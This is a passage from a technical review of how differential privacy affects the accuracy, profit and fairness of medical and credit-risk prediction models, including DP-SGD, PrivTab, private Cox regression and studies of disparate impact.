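| Worst city's ε | AUC |
|---|---|
| No privacy | 0.628 |
| 224 | 0.650 |
| 93 | 0.650 |
| 47 | 0.647 |
| 22 | 0.629 |
| 8 | 0.553 |
| 4 | 0.524 |
| 1 | 0.523 |

The model kept its accuracy only when the guarantee was too loose to give meaningful privacy. At ε = 8, it did no better than models that each city trained alone, and the share of HIV-positive men it flagged ranged from 12% to 73% across five runs that differed only in their random seeds.

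The best ordinary model, trained on the pooled data, had an AUC of only 0.696, so there was not much accuracy to lose. The data are also more than ten years old. Still, the results show clearly that the noise in DP-SGD caused the whole loss at small ε, since clipping without noise gave an AUC of 0.651, slightly better than training without clipping.

An earlier version of the study reported near-chance results at every noise level, which the researchers attributed to the small cohorts. The cause was a learning rate 40 times too low. With that setting, the model scored 0.534 even without added noise. A similar mistake may have inflated the accuracy losses in other published work, perhaps including the 2020 intensive-care study. In both that study and this one, the reported ε doesn't cover the tuning runs.

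The percentage of patients with the outcome can be misleading here because the number of positive cases also depends on the size of the dataset. HIV was much more common in the survey (10.5%) than death was in the hospital data (2%), but the HIV model had 248 positive cases to learn from and the mortality model had about 6,500.

### Large models and rare diagnoses

Noise also does more harm in larger models. Zoher Orabe and colleagues, whose study is in the University of Turku's repository, measured this on electrocardiograms (ECGs) from several hospitals. In 2026 Orabe, Vasankari and colleagues, in *Securing deep learning models with differential privacy for cardiovascular disease prediction*, compared several models at ε = 10. The AUCs below are averages that give each diagnosis equal weight:

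| Model | No privacy | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, 8.81 million weights | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Smaller version, 142,934 weights | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Transformer | 0.88 | 0.64 |

Convolutional networks detect short patterns anywhere in a signal, while transformers learn which parts of the signal to compare. Removing 98.4% of the convolutional network's parameters reduced its accuracy loss from 0.11 to 0.03. At the same noise level, the noise vector for the smaller network is about an eighth as long.

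Very large models clearly lose more accuracy under DP, but there is little evidence that a hospital gains by shrinking a model that is already small. Orabe and colleagues also tried logistic regression and a small neural network on measurements that experts had designed by hand, and both did badly even without DP. In the HIV study, a logistic regression with 52 weights did about as well under DP as a network with 9,857.

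In the ECG study, the four most common diagnoses lost at most 0.01 in AUC, while many of the rarer ones lost much more. A condition that made up 1.19% of the data lost 0.10, and one that made up 3.10% lost 0.28. Since the more common of the two lost more, rarity can't be the only cause. Some conditions may produce a weaker signal in the ECG. A hospital that looked only at the average across diagnoses would miss these losses.

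*Recovering Clinical Utility Under Differential Privacy* (2026), a federated study of heart disease, gives the same explanation as earlier work on rare outcomes, that the noise hides more of the weaker signal from high-risk patients, so the model misses more of them. But recall rose in Tertulino's experiment, probably because the private model got its own, more sensitive threshold. The hospital's choice of threshold therefore partly determines whether doctors see more missed cases or more false alarms.

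### Starting from public data

A model that has already learned general patterns from public data needs to learn less from the private records. Mohammadi and colleagues call this pretraining a consistent and effective way to reduce the accuracy loss. In one set of experiments they describe, networks trained with DP from scratch learned nothing useful from medical images, while pretrained networks kept most of their accuracy. Pretraining on ordinary speech also helped private models detect speech disorders.

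*The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) compares several starting points for private models that read X-rays, including models pretrained on public data such as everyday photographs or MIMIC-CXR, a set of patients' chest X-rays. As the title states, the kind of image affected the trade-off between privacy and accuracy more than the pretraining method did.

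This creates a new privacy problem, because the most useful images for pretraining come from other patients. The ε reported in that study covers only the X-rays in the second stage of training, so the patients in MIMIC-CXR get no protection unless the pretraining is private too. The researchers also tested a version with private pretraining, which gave each MIMIC-CXR image a separate guarantee of ε = 7.93. PrivTab, the tabular model described earlier, avoids the problem because its pretraining uses only simulated tables.

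### Noise on the records or on the result

Cox regression is the standard tool for estimating how long a patient is likely to survive. It compares each patient who died with everyone still being followed at that time, and uses these comparisons to estimate how much each factor, such as age, multiplies the risk of death. The C-index measures how well the model ranks patients by risk, on the same scale as AUC.

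Fukuyama, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Utility of Privacy-Preserving Cox Regression Under Data-Driven Clipping Bounds*, added noise at different points in this process. They could add it to the finished coefficients, to each patient's characteristics, or to everything in the record, including the survival time. The table gives the smallest ε they tested at which the C-index was within 0.05 of its ordinary value, using five public datasets and 1,000 simulations for each setting:

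| Data | Patients | Factors | Noise on the coefficients | Noise on patients' characteristics | Noise on the whole record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | 168 | 7 | 2 | 7 | 30 |
| Liver disease | 312 | 17 | 7 | 30 | 60 |
| Colon cancer | 929 | 11 | 2 | 10 | 30 |
| Breast cancer | 2,982 | 9 | 2 | 10 | 30 |
| Blood proteins | 6,524 | 7 | 0.5 | 5 | 10 |

Adding noise to the coefficients worked far better than adding it to the records in every dataset. Noise on the records, the local arrangement described earlier, has to hide each patient's actual values, however many patients there are.

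Accuracy also depends on the number of factors, because they share the privacy budget. With 17 factors and a total ε of 1, each gets about 0.06, and the program then records a yes-or-no fact about a patient correctly only about 51% of the time. Adding noise to survival times does further damage by scrambling the order of the deaths, so the model compares patients with the wrong groups. Dividing time into intervals did not solve this.

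These thresholds are optimistic because a formal privacy guarantee would need more noise. Fukuyama and colleagues scaled the noise using the smallest and largest values in the data, or the largest effect that any one patient had on a coefficient. These quantities reveal something about the patients, so none of the methods has a formal guarantee.

Medical researchers also use Cox regression to find out which factors affect survival, and this use is more sensitive to noise. At ε = 1, with noise added to patients' characteristics, 90–94% of the statistically significant factors were no longer significant. In four of the five datasets, recovering half of the significant factors took a larger ε than recovering the ranking of patients. The ranking is more robust because it depends on the sum of all the factors, in which errors partly cancel.

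Noise can also create false findings. In the blood-protein data, one protein measurement had no significant effect in the original analysis but became significant in nearly every simulation at ε = 100. This is probably because the protein is closely related to another that did have an effect, so when noise blurred the second protein's measurement, part of its effect appeared to come from the first.

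The paper reports that with noise on the coefficients, more than half of the significant factors were still lost even at ε = 1,000. This is probably a calculation error. At that setting, the noise is about a thousandth of the largest effect that any patient has on a coefficient, and the ordinary statistical uncertainty is at least about as large as that effect, so the noise should change almost nothing.

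*OCT-based optic neuropathy diagnosis using explainable and privacy-preserving machine learning* reports an exception to the general pattern, in random forests that diagnose optic nerve damage from eye-scan measurements. With noise added to the inputs at ε = 1, one model's AUC fell from 0.901 to 0.876 and another's from 0.914 to 0.896, a much smaller loss than in the Cox study at the same ε. The measurements may separate patients with and without nerve damage unusually well, or the two studies may count the privacy budget differently, since ε = 1 for each measurement protects a patient far less than ε = 1 for all of them together.

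### Private synthetic records

A hospital can instead use DP to generate artificial patient records and share those. Any number of researchers could then train models on them without using more of the privacy budget, but the noise has to be added to the generator. Artificial records are not automatically safe without DP. *Addressing the Challenges in Using Synthetic Data for Health Research*, a paper on cardiology, warns that they can leak personal information and that most published studies do not test for this.

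So far, the private versions have not been very useful for prediction. *Benchmarking privacy and utility in synthetic tabular cohorts for Alzheimer's disease research* found that synthetic data generators with formal DP guarantees protected patients' privacy well but produced data of little use. The neural generators did badly with or without DP, which the researchers attributed to the small number of patients.

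*How to Train Private Clinical Language Models* (2025) compares artificial data with direct private training on a different task, assigning diagnosis codes to patients' notes. A non-private model had an F1 of 0.52. Direct private training reached about 0.26 at ε = 2, and the best private method recovered 63% of the non-private score at ε = 6. Training on private artificial notes gave about 0.22 at every ε. Since a larger ε didn't help, the main limit was probably the quality of the artificial notes, not the noise.

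*Differentially Private and Fairness-Audited Score Diffusion for Irregular Longitudinal Health Records* (Ahmed, September 2026) tested a generator of artificial records for patients measured repeatedly at irregular times. The generator's privacy guarantee covers each patient's whole history, with ε = 12. A model trained on the artificial records and tested on other patients had an AUPRC of 0.342 for predicting a rare deterioration that affected about 9% of patients. Training on resampled copies of the original records gave 0.378, and random guessing would give about 0.09.

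That looks like a small loss, but a simpler private generator did better, scoring 0.371 in the paper's table and 0.415 in its text. None of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Ahmed also reports that the method had the best-calibrated probabilities of those tested, with a Brier score (the average squared error of the predicted probabilities) of 0.088. But predicting a 9.2% risk for everyone would do slightly better, scoring about 0.084. All the patients were simulated, 720 in each of five test populations, so the study gives no evidence about how the method would work on real hospital records.

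## How much accuracy and money lenders lose

Public loan datasets range from about 1,000 borrowers to more than a million, and default is usually more common in them than death is in hospital data. With tens of thousands of borrowers, the best private methods rank applicants about as well as an ordinary logistic regression, even under strict privacy. With only a thousand borrowers, strict privacy greatly reduces accuracy. Lenders also need to know how much money they lose from reduced accuracy, because one default can wipe out the earnings from several good loans.

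### What a few missed defaults cost

Suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants, of whom 1,000 would default, and refuses the 2,000 with the highest predicted risk. It earns 100 dollars on each repaid loan and loses 600 on each default. The lender refuses 500 of the applicants who would default if it uses an ordinary model, and 450 if it uses a private one.

| | Ordinary model | Private model | No model, lend to everyone |
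|---|---|---|---|
| Defaulters refused | 500 | 450 | 0 |
| Good customers refused | 1,500 | 1,550 | 0 |
| Loans repaid | 7,500 | 7,450 | 9,000 |
| Loans in default | 500 | 550 | 1,000 |
| Profit in dollars | 450,000 | 415,000 | 300,000 |

Each defaulter that the private model misses costs the lender 700 dollars, made up of 600 lost on the bad loan and 100 that the lender would have earned from the good customer it refused instead. The total loss is 35,000 dollars, which is 8% of the profit and 23% of the 150,000 dollars that the ordinary model adds compared with lending to everyone. If the private model caught fewer than 286 defaulters among its 2,000 refusals, the lender would earn more by lending to everyone.

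A change of this size looks small in AUC. If the risk scores of defaulters and good customers follow bell curves of equal width, the ordinary model has an AUC of about 0.75 and the private one about 0.72. The model stops being useful at an AUC of about 0.59.

The percentage also depends on the lender's margin. If the lender earned 70 dollars per repaid loan instead of 100, the same 50 missed defaulters would cut its profit by 15%, from 225,000 to 191,500 dollars.

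### Private methods for tables

Logistic regression is the easiest model to train privately on tabular data because it has few weights. But it can't learn that a high balance is risky only for people who have also missed payments, unless someone adds that combination to the data.

Decision trees find such combinations by sorting borrowers by a series of questions, like whether they missed a payment last month. Each borrower ends up in one group, called a leaf, and the tree uses that leaf's default rate as its prediction. A simple private forest selects the questions at random, without using the records, and uses its whole privacy budget on noisy counts of the defaulters in each leaf.

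Adding trees makes an ordinary forest more accurate but can make a private one worse, because the trees share a privacy budget. Suppose 100 trees share a budget of ε = 1, so each has 0.01. The noise in each count has a standard deviation of about 141. If a lender has 24,000 borrowers and each tree has eight equal leaves, a leaf holds 3,000 people, and the noise shifts its default rate by about 4.7 percentage points. Averaging over the 100 trees cuts this to about 0.5 points. With 800 borrowers, a leaf holds only 100 people, and the error after averaging is about 14 points. A single tree with the full budget would have a tenth of that error from noise but would be a cruder model.

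Boosted trees, which many lenders prefer, are harder to make private. Each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, so training uses the records again for every tree, and it normally also searches them for the best way to split them. Explainable boosting machines are a simpler version that handles one fact at a time and builds a separate curve for each, showing, for example, how risk changes with income.

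In 2021, Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft published a private version of the explainable boosting machine, a model that predicts risk by adding up one curve for each fact about a borrower. The program splits the range of one fact at random places, adds up the model's current errors for the borrowers in each segment, and adds noise to each sum. It uses the noisy sums to adjust that fact's curve slightly, moves on to the next fact, and repeats the cycle many times. Random splits use none of the privacy budget, so all of it can go towards the sums. Nori and colleagues reported little loss of accuracy even with strict guarantees. Staff can also inspect the finished curves and correct mistakes caused by the noise, such as a dip in predicted risk at three missed payments. These corrections use no extra budget as long as staff don't go back to the records to make them.

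### An early test on loan losses

*Differential Privacy for Credit Risk Model* (Akkinepally and Sharma, 2021) reports one of the first tests designed around a bank's needs. Akkinepally and Sharma, who worked at the consulting firm Synechron, used software from LeapYear, a company that sold tools for private data analysis. The software lets an analyst prepare data and train models without seeing any individual record, and it tracks the privacy budget. This protects borrowers from the bank's own staff as well as from people who later use the model.

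The researchers used data on about 39,000 loans from LendingClub, an American online lending platform, to predict the lender's total loss. For each loan, they used separate models to predict the probability of default, the amount outstanding at default, and the share of that amount the lender would not recover. They multiplied the three predictions, then added up the results for all the loans. They repeated this on eight samples, once with ordinary software and once with LeapYear's.

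The actual loss averaged 8.32 million dollars. The ordinary models predicted 7.11 million on average and the private ones 7.00 million, so both fell short by around 15%. Privacy changed the average prediction by less than 2%, but the differences were larger in single runs. The private prediction was 11% higher than the ordinary one in one sample and 9% lower in another. The private models came closer to the actual loss in three of the eight runs.

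Akkinepally and Sharma concluded that private models perform comparably to ordinary ones, but their test is weak evidence for this. They report no ε, so readers can't tell how much protection the borrowers got. They also tested the models on the same loans they had used for training, which would hide overfitting. A total can be nearly right even when the individual predictions are bad, because overestimates for some borrowers cancel underestimates for others. A bank mainly needs the total to set aside reserves against future losses, but it needs the individual predictions to decide who gets a loan.

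### How PrivTab summarises a table

PrivTab, the tabular foundation model that Alrawajfeh and colleagues released in October 2026, adds noise to a summary of the borrowers' records instead of to a model's weights. It first turns each borrower's row, including whether they defaulted, into a list of 256 numbers. It processes each row separately, so no borrower affects anyone else's list.

The summary starts as 128 entries with pretrained values. PrivTab compares each entry with every borrower and gives the borrower a weight between −1 and 1. It then scales each borrower's list of numbers to length 1, multiplies it by the weight and adds up the results. Like clipping in DP-SGD, this limits the effect of unusual records, because each record can add a length of at most 1 to each entry.

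PrivTab then adds random noise to all 128 sums. It updates each entry using the others, then goes through the borrowers twice more with the updated entries, adding new noise each time. To score an applicant, it compares their exact details with the finished summary and returns a probability of default. The developers also added this noise when they pretrained the model on millions of simulated tables, so it learned how much to rely on a noisy summary.

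The amount of noise depends on ε but not on the number of borrowers. Its standard deviation in any one direction is about 98 at ε = 1.6 and about 784 at ε = 0.16. The sums can grow with the number of borrowers. With 800 borrowers, a sum's maximum length is 800, so at ε = 0.16 the noise may be as large as the signal. With 24,000 borrowers, the maximum length is 24,000.

### The effect of size

Alrawajfeh and colleagues compared PrivTab with a private logistic regression and a private neural network on 33 public datasets, at six privacy levels. They trained each method on 80% of the records, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with ten random splits.

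Three of the datasets show how much size matters. Credit card default contains the 30,000 Taiwanese clients who also appear in other studies described above. German Credit has 1,000 loan applicants, and Maternal health risk has records of 1,014 women. The table gives PrivTab's AUC on each:

| ε | Credit card default | German Credit | Maternal health risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.743 | 0.584 | 0.603 |
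| 0.34 | 0.742 | 0.602 | 0.694 |
| 0.73 | 0.750 | 0.687 | 0.761 |
| 1.6 | 0.750 | 0.707 | 0.787 |
| 3.4 | 0.752 | 0.727 | 0.809 |
| 7.6 | 0.751 | 0.733 | 0.817 |
| No privacy, logistic regression | 0.742 | 0.720 | 0.793 |

The researchers state their privacy levels in Gaussian differential privacy, and the ε values here are conversions at δ = 0.00001. Their guarantee covers swapping one person's record for another's, a bigger change than adding or removing a record. Under the add-or-remove definition used in earlier sections, the same noise would give PrivTab an ε about half as large.

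On the large dataset, PrivTab matched ordinary logistic regression even at the strictest setting. On German Credit, its AUC at the strictest setting was 0.584, which is about the level where the lender in the invented example might as well lend to everyone, and it needed an ε of about 3.4 to match ordinary logistic regression. The private method that Wahdany and colleagues tried on the same applicants did much worse, and was little better than guessing even at ε = 10.

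At the two strictest privacy settings, the noise was also greater than any used in PrivTab's pretraining, which went no lower than about ε = 0.57. This may be why private logistic regression did better on the maternal records at ε = 0.16, with an AUC of 0.673 against PrivTab's 0.603.

Across all 33 datasets, PrivTab's AUC at ε = 0.34 was on average 0.077 below that of ordinary logistic regression. Private logistic regression was 0.093 below and the private neural network 0.148 below. At ε = 7.6, the private neural network matched ordinary logistic regression, while PrivTab was 0.009 below and private logistic regression 0.024 below.

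Results for predicting business failures were mixed. For 6,819 Taiwanese companies, PrivTab's AUC rose from 0.740 at ε = 0.16 to 0.929 at ε = 7.6, slightly above ordinary logistic regression's 0.923. For 5,910 Polish companies, no private method scored above 0.80 at any setting, while ordinary logistic regression scored 0.881. The two datasets are similar in size, so a lender can't predict how much accuracy it will lose from the number of records alone.

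The comparison includes no tree models, with or without privacy. Logistic regression is a weak baseline, so matching it does not show that PrivTab would match a lender's best boosted trees. PrivTab's results on the credit-card data also barely improved after ε = 0.73, while the neural network's AUC kept rising, reaching 0.766 at ε = 7.6. A lender with plenty of data and a loose privacy budget may therefore do better by training its own model.

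The main results also assume that the lender can rescale its columns without using any privacy budget. In a separate test at a total of ε = 1.6, the researchers counted this step against the budget. They had a language model use the public column descriptions to propose a plausible range for each column, such as 18 to 100 for age. The program cut off values outside these ranges and computed noisy averages, which left the equivalent of about ε = 1.2 for the summary. On four of the five datasets, the suggested ranges worked about as well as the true minimum and maximum values. None of the five was a credit-scoring dataset.

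PrivTab's privacy guarantee also assumes one row per person, so someone with several loans in the table gets less protection. PrivTab outputs only categories, so it can predict whether a borrower will default but not how much of the debt the lender will recover.

### Good rankings and bad probabilities

Log loss measures how accurate a model's predicted probabilities are. It is the average of −ln($p$), where $p$ is the probability the model gave to what actually happened, so a confident mistake costs a lot. Lower is better. The table compares the methods on the credit-card data:

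| Method | AUC, ε = 0.16 | AUC, ε = 7.6 | Log loss, ε = 0.16 | Log loss, ε = 7.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private logistic regression | 0.709 | 0.716 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| Private neural network | 0.689 | 0.766 | 0.488 | 0.457 |
| PrivTab | 0.743 | 0.751 | 0.457 | 0.450 |

Ordinary logistic regression had a log loss of 0.455. Predicting the actual default rate, 22%, for every client would give about 0.53. The private logistic regression ranked clients fairly well, but its probabilities were much worse than predicting 22% for everyone. A lender that used them to price loans would have charged many customers the wrong rate.

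Clipping probably made the model overconfident. Alrawajfeh and colleagues used a very low clipping limit for this model, so nearly every gradient ended up the same length, however small the error behind it. Training then keeps pushing the weights in the same direction after the probabilities are about right. Noise can't be the main problem, because the log loss hardly improved when ε rose from 0.16 to 7.6. A larger clipping limit, or a final step that privately corrects the probabilities, might fix much of the overconfidence.

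At ε = 1.6, PrivTab scored 0.750 on ranking and private logistic regression scored 0.716. This gap of 0.034 is about the same as the one between the ordinary and private models in the invented example, which was worth 8% of the lender's profit. A lender with 30,000 customers can therefore lose more money by choosing the wrong private method than by making its model private.

### What the ordinary version leaks

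TabPFN v3 and TabICL v2, which have no privacy protection, exposed a few women in the maternal data almost completely and leaked a good deal about the others. Over 4,000 random halves of the 1,014 records, the attack AUC per woman averaged 0.69 for TabPFN and 0.71 for TabICL. For the most exposed 5% of the women, it was at least 0.86 and 0.98, respectively. With PrivTab at ε = 7.6, the same 5% had attack AUCs of at least 0.55. The guarantee at that setting allows an AUC of up to 0.87, so a better attack might expose them more. At ε = 1.6 the limit is 0.61, and the attack reached about 0.53 for this group.

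### When borrowers default, and sharing models between lenders

Lenders lose more when a borrower defaults early, but a model that predicts only whether a borrower will default treats all defaults alike. Suppose a borrower is repaying 2,400 dollars at 100 a month. The lender is still owed 2,200 dollars if she stops after two months, but only 400 if she stops after 20. *FSL-BDP* therefore estimates the risk of default in each period of the loan, given that the borrower has kept paying until then. The model also learns from borrowers whose loans are still running, using the months they have already paid.

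The study imitates a group of lenders that can't pool their records. It splits three real loan datasets by location and trains a shared neural network by federated learning:

| Dataset | Loans | Default rate | Split into |
|---|---|---|---|
| LendingClub, consumer loans | 1,660,791 | 12.8% | 27 US states |
| US Small Business Administration, business loans | 753,258 | 4.5% | 32 US states |
| Bondora, European consumer loans | 218,559 | 32.5% | 3 countries |

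In federated training, each location trains with clipping and noise, and a central server averages the updated models. The researchers compared ordinary DP with Bayesian DP, the weaker guarantee that depends on typical data. When all the loan data was in one place, ordinary DP gave better predictions. Federated training improved the Bayesian version by 7.0% and the ordinary one by 1.4%, which put the Bayesian version ahead at most locations and close to the model trained without privacy protection.

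The researchers conclude that lenders should test a privacy method in the arrangement they will use, which seems sound. But the two ranked methods give different kinds of privacy guarantee. Ordinary accounting assumes at every step that the protected borrower has the largest gradient that clipping allows. Bayesian accounting swaps in other borrowers at random and measures how much the training step changes. If a typical swap changes it by a tenth of the worst case, the measured privacy loss is about a hundredth as large. A borrower with a very unusual record may cause the full change, but such borrowers appear too rarely in the random swaps to affect the measurement much.

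Part of the Bayesian version's accuracy therefore comes from its weaker privacy guarantee. That doesn't explain why federated training changed the methods' ranking, though, because averaging updates from many locations should cancel some of the noise under both methods.

### Hiding applicants from the lender

The largest losses reported in lending come from a different use of DP. *Enabling Humanitarian Applications with Targeted Differential Privacy* (Kohli and Blumenstock, 2024) studies a Nigerian company that makes loans of about 10 dollars through mobile phones. Many of its customers have no bank account, so the company judges them by how they use their phones, such as how many international calls they make. Phone records can reveal a person's religion, politics and friends, so the researchers asked what would happen if the company received only a protected version of the records.

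The researchers had 15 facts about the phone use of each of 20,788 people. In their simulation, the holder of the phone data adds noise to each person's record before passing it to the lender, which trains its model and scores people on the noisy records. With DP at ε of about 3, the credit model's accuracy fell by about 16%, and the reported loss of profit was 430%. The researchers also tried k-anonymity, which blurs the records until each person looks the same as at least one other, without adding random noise. Accuracy fell by about the same amount, and the reported loss of profit was 476%.

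The paper seems to have measured each change in profit against the new profit instead of the original one. On that reading, DP reduced the lender's profit to about 19% of its original level, a fall of 81%, and k-anonymity reduced it to about 17%, so the lender would still have made a little money. Taken literally, a 430% fall would turn a profit of 100 dollars into a loss of 330. The first reading also fits the results for a weaker form of DP, described below, which the researchers report cut profit by 12% and gave 79% more profit than ordinary DP.

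Kohli and Blumenstock's formula also makes errors look expensive because it assumes that a defaulter repays nothing and subtracts the lost earnings whenever the lender refuses a good customer. In the invented example, subtracting those lost earnings would reduce the ordinary model's profit to 300,000 dollars and the private model's to 260,000, so the same 50 missed defaulters would lower profit by 13% instead of 8%. Another weakness is that the study labeled people low-risk or high-risk by the company's own credit score rather than by whether they repaid. It therefore measures how well a model can reproduce that score from noisy data, and its profit figures are estimates based on that measurement.

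A large loss was still to be expected, because DP on the applicant's own record limits how well the lender can tell a good applicant from a bad one. At ε = 1, and ignoring δ, no method can make the right decision more than 73% of the time for both a good and a bad applicant who differ only in their own records. The lender is now in the same position as an attacker trying to tell whether Maria was in the training data, who faces the same 73% limit. To be right 99% of the time for both applicants, the lender would need an ε of at least 4.6.

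Kohli and Blumenstock therefore proposed a weaker guarantee, targeted DP, which hides only small differences between people. They scale the data so that two people's records are at most a distance of 2 apart. Ordinary DP must make any two people hard to tell apart, even at that distance, while targeted DP does this only for people within a distance $B$ of each other. With $B$ = 0.1, it can use a twentieth of the noise. The lender can still tell a heavy phone user from someone who hardly calls anybody, but learns little about exactly how many calls each person makes.

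At this setting, the paper reports a 12% loss of profit. Protection against singling out one person in the noisy data was 11% lower than under ordinary DP, and protection against guessing a missing fact about someone was 9% higher. These two figures come from particular attacks, so better attacks could change them. The formal guarantee is much weaker. Two very different people are 20 steps of size 0.1 apart, so an ε of 3 per step becomes an ε of 60 between them, which is practically no protection. In practice, the lender can learn roughly what kind of phone user each applicant is, which may be what the applicant most wanted to hide.

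Private training avoids this conflict because it leaves the applicant's own record unchanged. Kohli and Blumenstock mention in a footnote that the phone company and the lender could train a private model together, using cryptography so that neither sees the other's records, and then apply it to the applicants' true phone data. The lender would have to be willing to share its credit outcomes inside that protected computation.

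Nobody has measured how much the Nigerian lender would have lost by training privately, but its 20,788 customers are closer in number to the 30,000 in the credit-card data than to the 1,000 in German Credit. If private training affected the phone data as it did the credit-card data, the loss at an ε of about 3 would probably be small.

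## Which borrowers and patients bear the errors

A small average loss of accuracy can hide a large loss for a small group. Suppose a lender scores 10,000 applicants, of whom 500 are self-employed. If differential privacy (DP) adds 100 errors among the self-employed and changes nothing for anyone else, overall accuracy falls by one percentage point, but accuracy for the self-employed falls by 20 points. Early experiments on photographs and tweets found uneven losses of this kind. A much larger medical study found that accuracy fell by about the same amount for most groups of patients.

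### How a small group loses out

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, were the first to show that differentially private training can reduce accuracy more for some groups than for others. In their most detailed test, they trained a neural network to recognise handwritten digits after cutting the number of 8s in the training data from 5,851 to 500. They left the number of 2s unchanged. Without DP, the network recognised 97% of the 8s and 99% of the 2s. With DP-SGD at ε = 6.23, it recognised 77% of the 8s and 98% of the 2s.

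They then tried clipping and noise separately. With either one alone, the network still recognised 93% of the 8s, so most of the damage came from the combination. Clipping shortens the long gradients of the rare 8s, but without noise the shortened gradients still add up over thousands of steps. Noise without clipping does little harm because the long gradients are large compared with the noise.

With both clipping and noise, the 8s' gradients were still about 110 times the clipping limit, $C$, after 60 passes through the data, so clipping removed more than 99% of their length. A batch of 256 images contained two or three 8s, which together could add a length of at most 3$C$ to a step, while the noise vector for the network's 431,000 weights was about 525$C$ long. Longer training did not close the accuracy gap. Larger batches narrowed it but used more of the privacy budget.

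DP also reduced accuracy more for darker-skinned faces in a test on photographs of 29,500 lighter-skinned and 500 darker-skinned people. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov split another set of faces into 72 groups by age, gender and skin colour, the groups for which the non-private model was least accurate tended to lose the most accuracy. Group size did not fully explain the losses. In a test on wildlife photographs, the private model still recognised reptiles well, although they were one of the smaller classes. None of these tests used health or loan data.

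*Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) is one attempt to prevent such losses. One option is to let the affected group keep longer gradients. The noise must then be large enough to hide the longest gradient anyone may contribute, so the other groups get more noise as well.

### Age and sex in medical images

Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models*, trained a network on 153,502 chest X-rays from a German hospital to recognise eight findings, such as fluid around the lungs. They first pretrained it on public X-rays. The table gives the average AUC on other patients' images:

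| Group | Training images | No privacy | ε = 7.89 | ε = 0.29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100,659 | 0.895 | 0.871 | 0.827 |
| Women | 52,843 | 0.901 | 0.877 | 0.839 |
| Under 30 | 4,279 | 0.916 | 0.897 | 0.865 |
| 30–59 | 42,340 | 0.910 | 0.890 | 0.852 |
| 60–69 | 36,882 | 0.897 | 0.873 | 0.830 |
| 70–79 | 48,864 | 0.887 | 0.863 | 0.817 |
| 80 and over | 21,137 | 0.882 | 0.855 | 0.813 |

Performance fell by almost the same amount for men and women. Patients under 30 accounted for less than 3% of the images, yet performance was best for them at every setting and fell the least. The researchers think this is because younger patients cooperate better during the scan and have fewer other illnesses, which makes their X-rays easier to read.

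A study of medical images concluded that private training largely does not add to discrimination by age or sex. It measured fairness by comparing the share of correct predictions in each group, and the disadvantage of patients over 70 stayed roughly constant as ε fell. The AUCs are slightly less reassuring, because the gap between the youngest and oldest groups grew from about 0.03 without DP to about 0.05 at ε = 0.29. The study has no results by race, and its ε applies to a single image, although patients had about four each.

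The performance lost to privacy depended more on the difficulty of a diagnosis than on the number of examples. At ε = 7.89, the loss ranged from 0.016 for fluid around the right lung to 0.038 for congestion. It tended to be largest for findings that the non-private model already handled badly, and it had almost no correlation with how common a finding was. Private models for electrocardiograms also lost more performance on some conditions than on rarer ones.

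The same researchers also trained a model to detect pancreatic cancer from only 975 CT scans, without pretraining. At ε = 0.29, the share of correct predictions was 9.5 percentage points lower for the second-oldest quarter of patients than for the others, compared with 0.3 points lower without DP. This is weak evidence that small datasets and strict privacy budgets can widen gaps between age groups, because that quarter had only 79 test patients and the oldest quarter was only 2 points behind.

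### Black and white patients in intensive care

Suriyakumar and colleagues measured gaps between Black and white patients in the AUC, positive prediction rate, true positive rate and true negative rate of intensive-care models. DP barely changed these gaps, which the researchers attributed to the collapse in accuracy. With an AUC of 0.60, the private mortality model barely separated patients who died from those who survived, so its accuracy had little room to differ between groups.

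Suriyakumar and colleagues therefore also used influence functions, which they had already used to compare patients who died with survivors. In the ordinary mortality model, the training patients who most helped predictions for new Black patients were Black, but under strict privacy they were white. The researchers regard this as unfair even when the usual fairness gaps look acceptable, because doctors have long judged everyone by evidence from white men.

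The average influence on new Black patients gives a less clear picture. Positive numbers mean that the records helped:

| Training patients | No privacy | Strict privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| White | 0.48 | −0.40 |

With DP, Black patients' records became less helpful on average but stayed helpful, while white patients' records became harmful. The spread around these averages is much larger than the averages. The analysis covers only logistic regression models that predict deaths. It is reasonable evidence that DP weakens the influence of Black patients' records, but not that this gives Black patients worse predictions than white patients.

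### Why the studies disagree

Differential privacy should reduce accuracy most for a group when the model has to learn something from that group alone. If missed payments predict default equally well for employees and the self-employed, the model learns the rule from everybody, and accuracy for the self-employed falls little. But a month without income may be a bad sign for an employee and normal for a self-employed builder. The model can learn this difference only from the records of self-employed borrowers, and the noise added for privacy may hide it.

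The digit experiment is an extreme case of this, because a network learns little about what an 8 looks like from pictures of other digits. Pneumonia probably looks much the same in men and women, so X-rays from one sex help a model read those from the other. Pretraining also helps, and Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found that it mainly benefited under-represented groups. In the intensive-care study, the private models were too inaccurate for the usual fairness measures to be very informative.

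### Borrowers near the cut-off

In a University of Nottingham thesis, *A Consumer Centred Investigation of Differentially Private Risk Assessment Models*, Pena (2024) examined how differential privacy would affect consumer credit in the UK. The thesis combines experiments on private models with interviews and focus groups.

The experiments compared private versions of boosted trees, random forests and logistic regression on 10,460 American home-equity credit records, census income data and a small invented dataset. Boosted trees did best overall. On the home-equity data, at ε above 4, their accuracy was only 0.02 to 0.03 below a non-private boosted model's.

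Pena then measured the loss of accuracy separately for each value of each column, such as each income band, and found that unequal losses were rare. But Pena counted a loss as unequal only if it was at least ten times other groups' losses, so a loss of nine percentage points in one group and one point in the others would not have counted. The home-equity records mainly describe people's finances, so they can't show whether women or ethnic minorities lose more.

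Many of the unequal losses appeared at the strictest privacy settings, where the private model did little better than guessing for everyone. At those settings, the groups that the ordinary model had predicted well lost the most accuracy, which is the opposite of the pattern in the face photographs.

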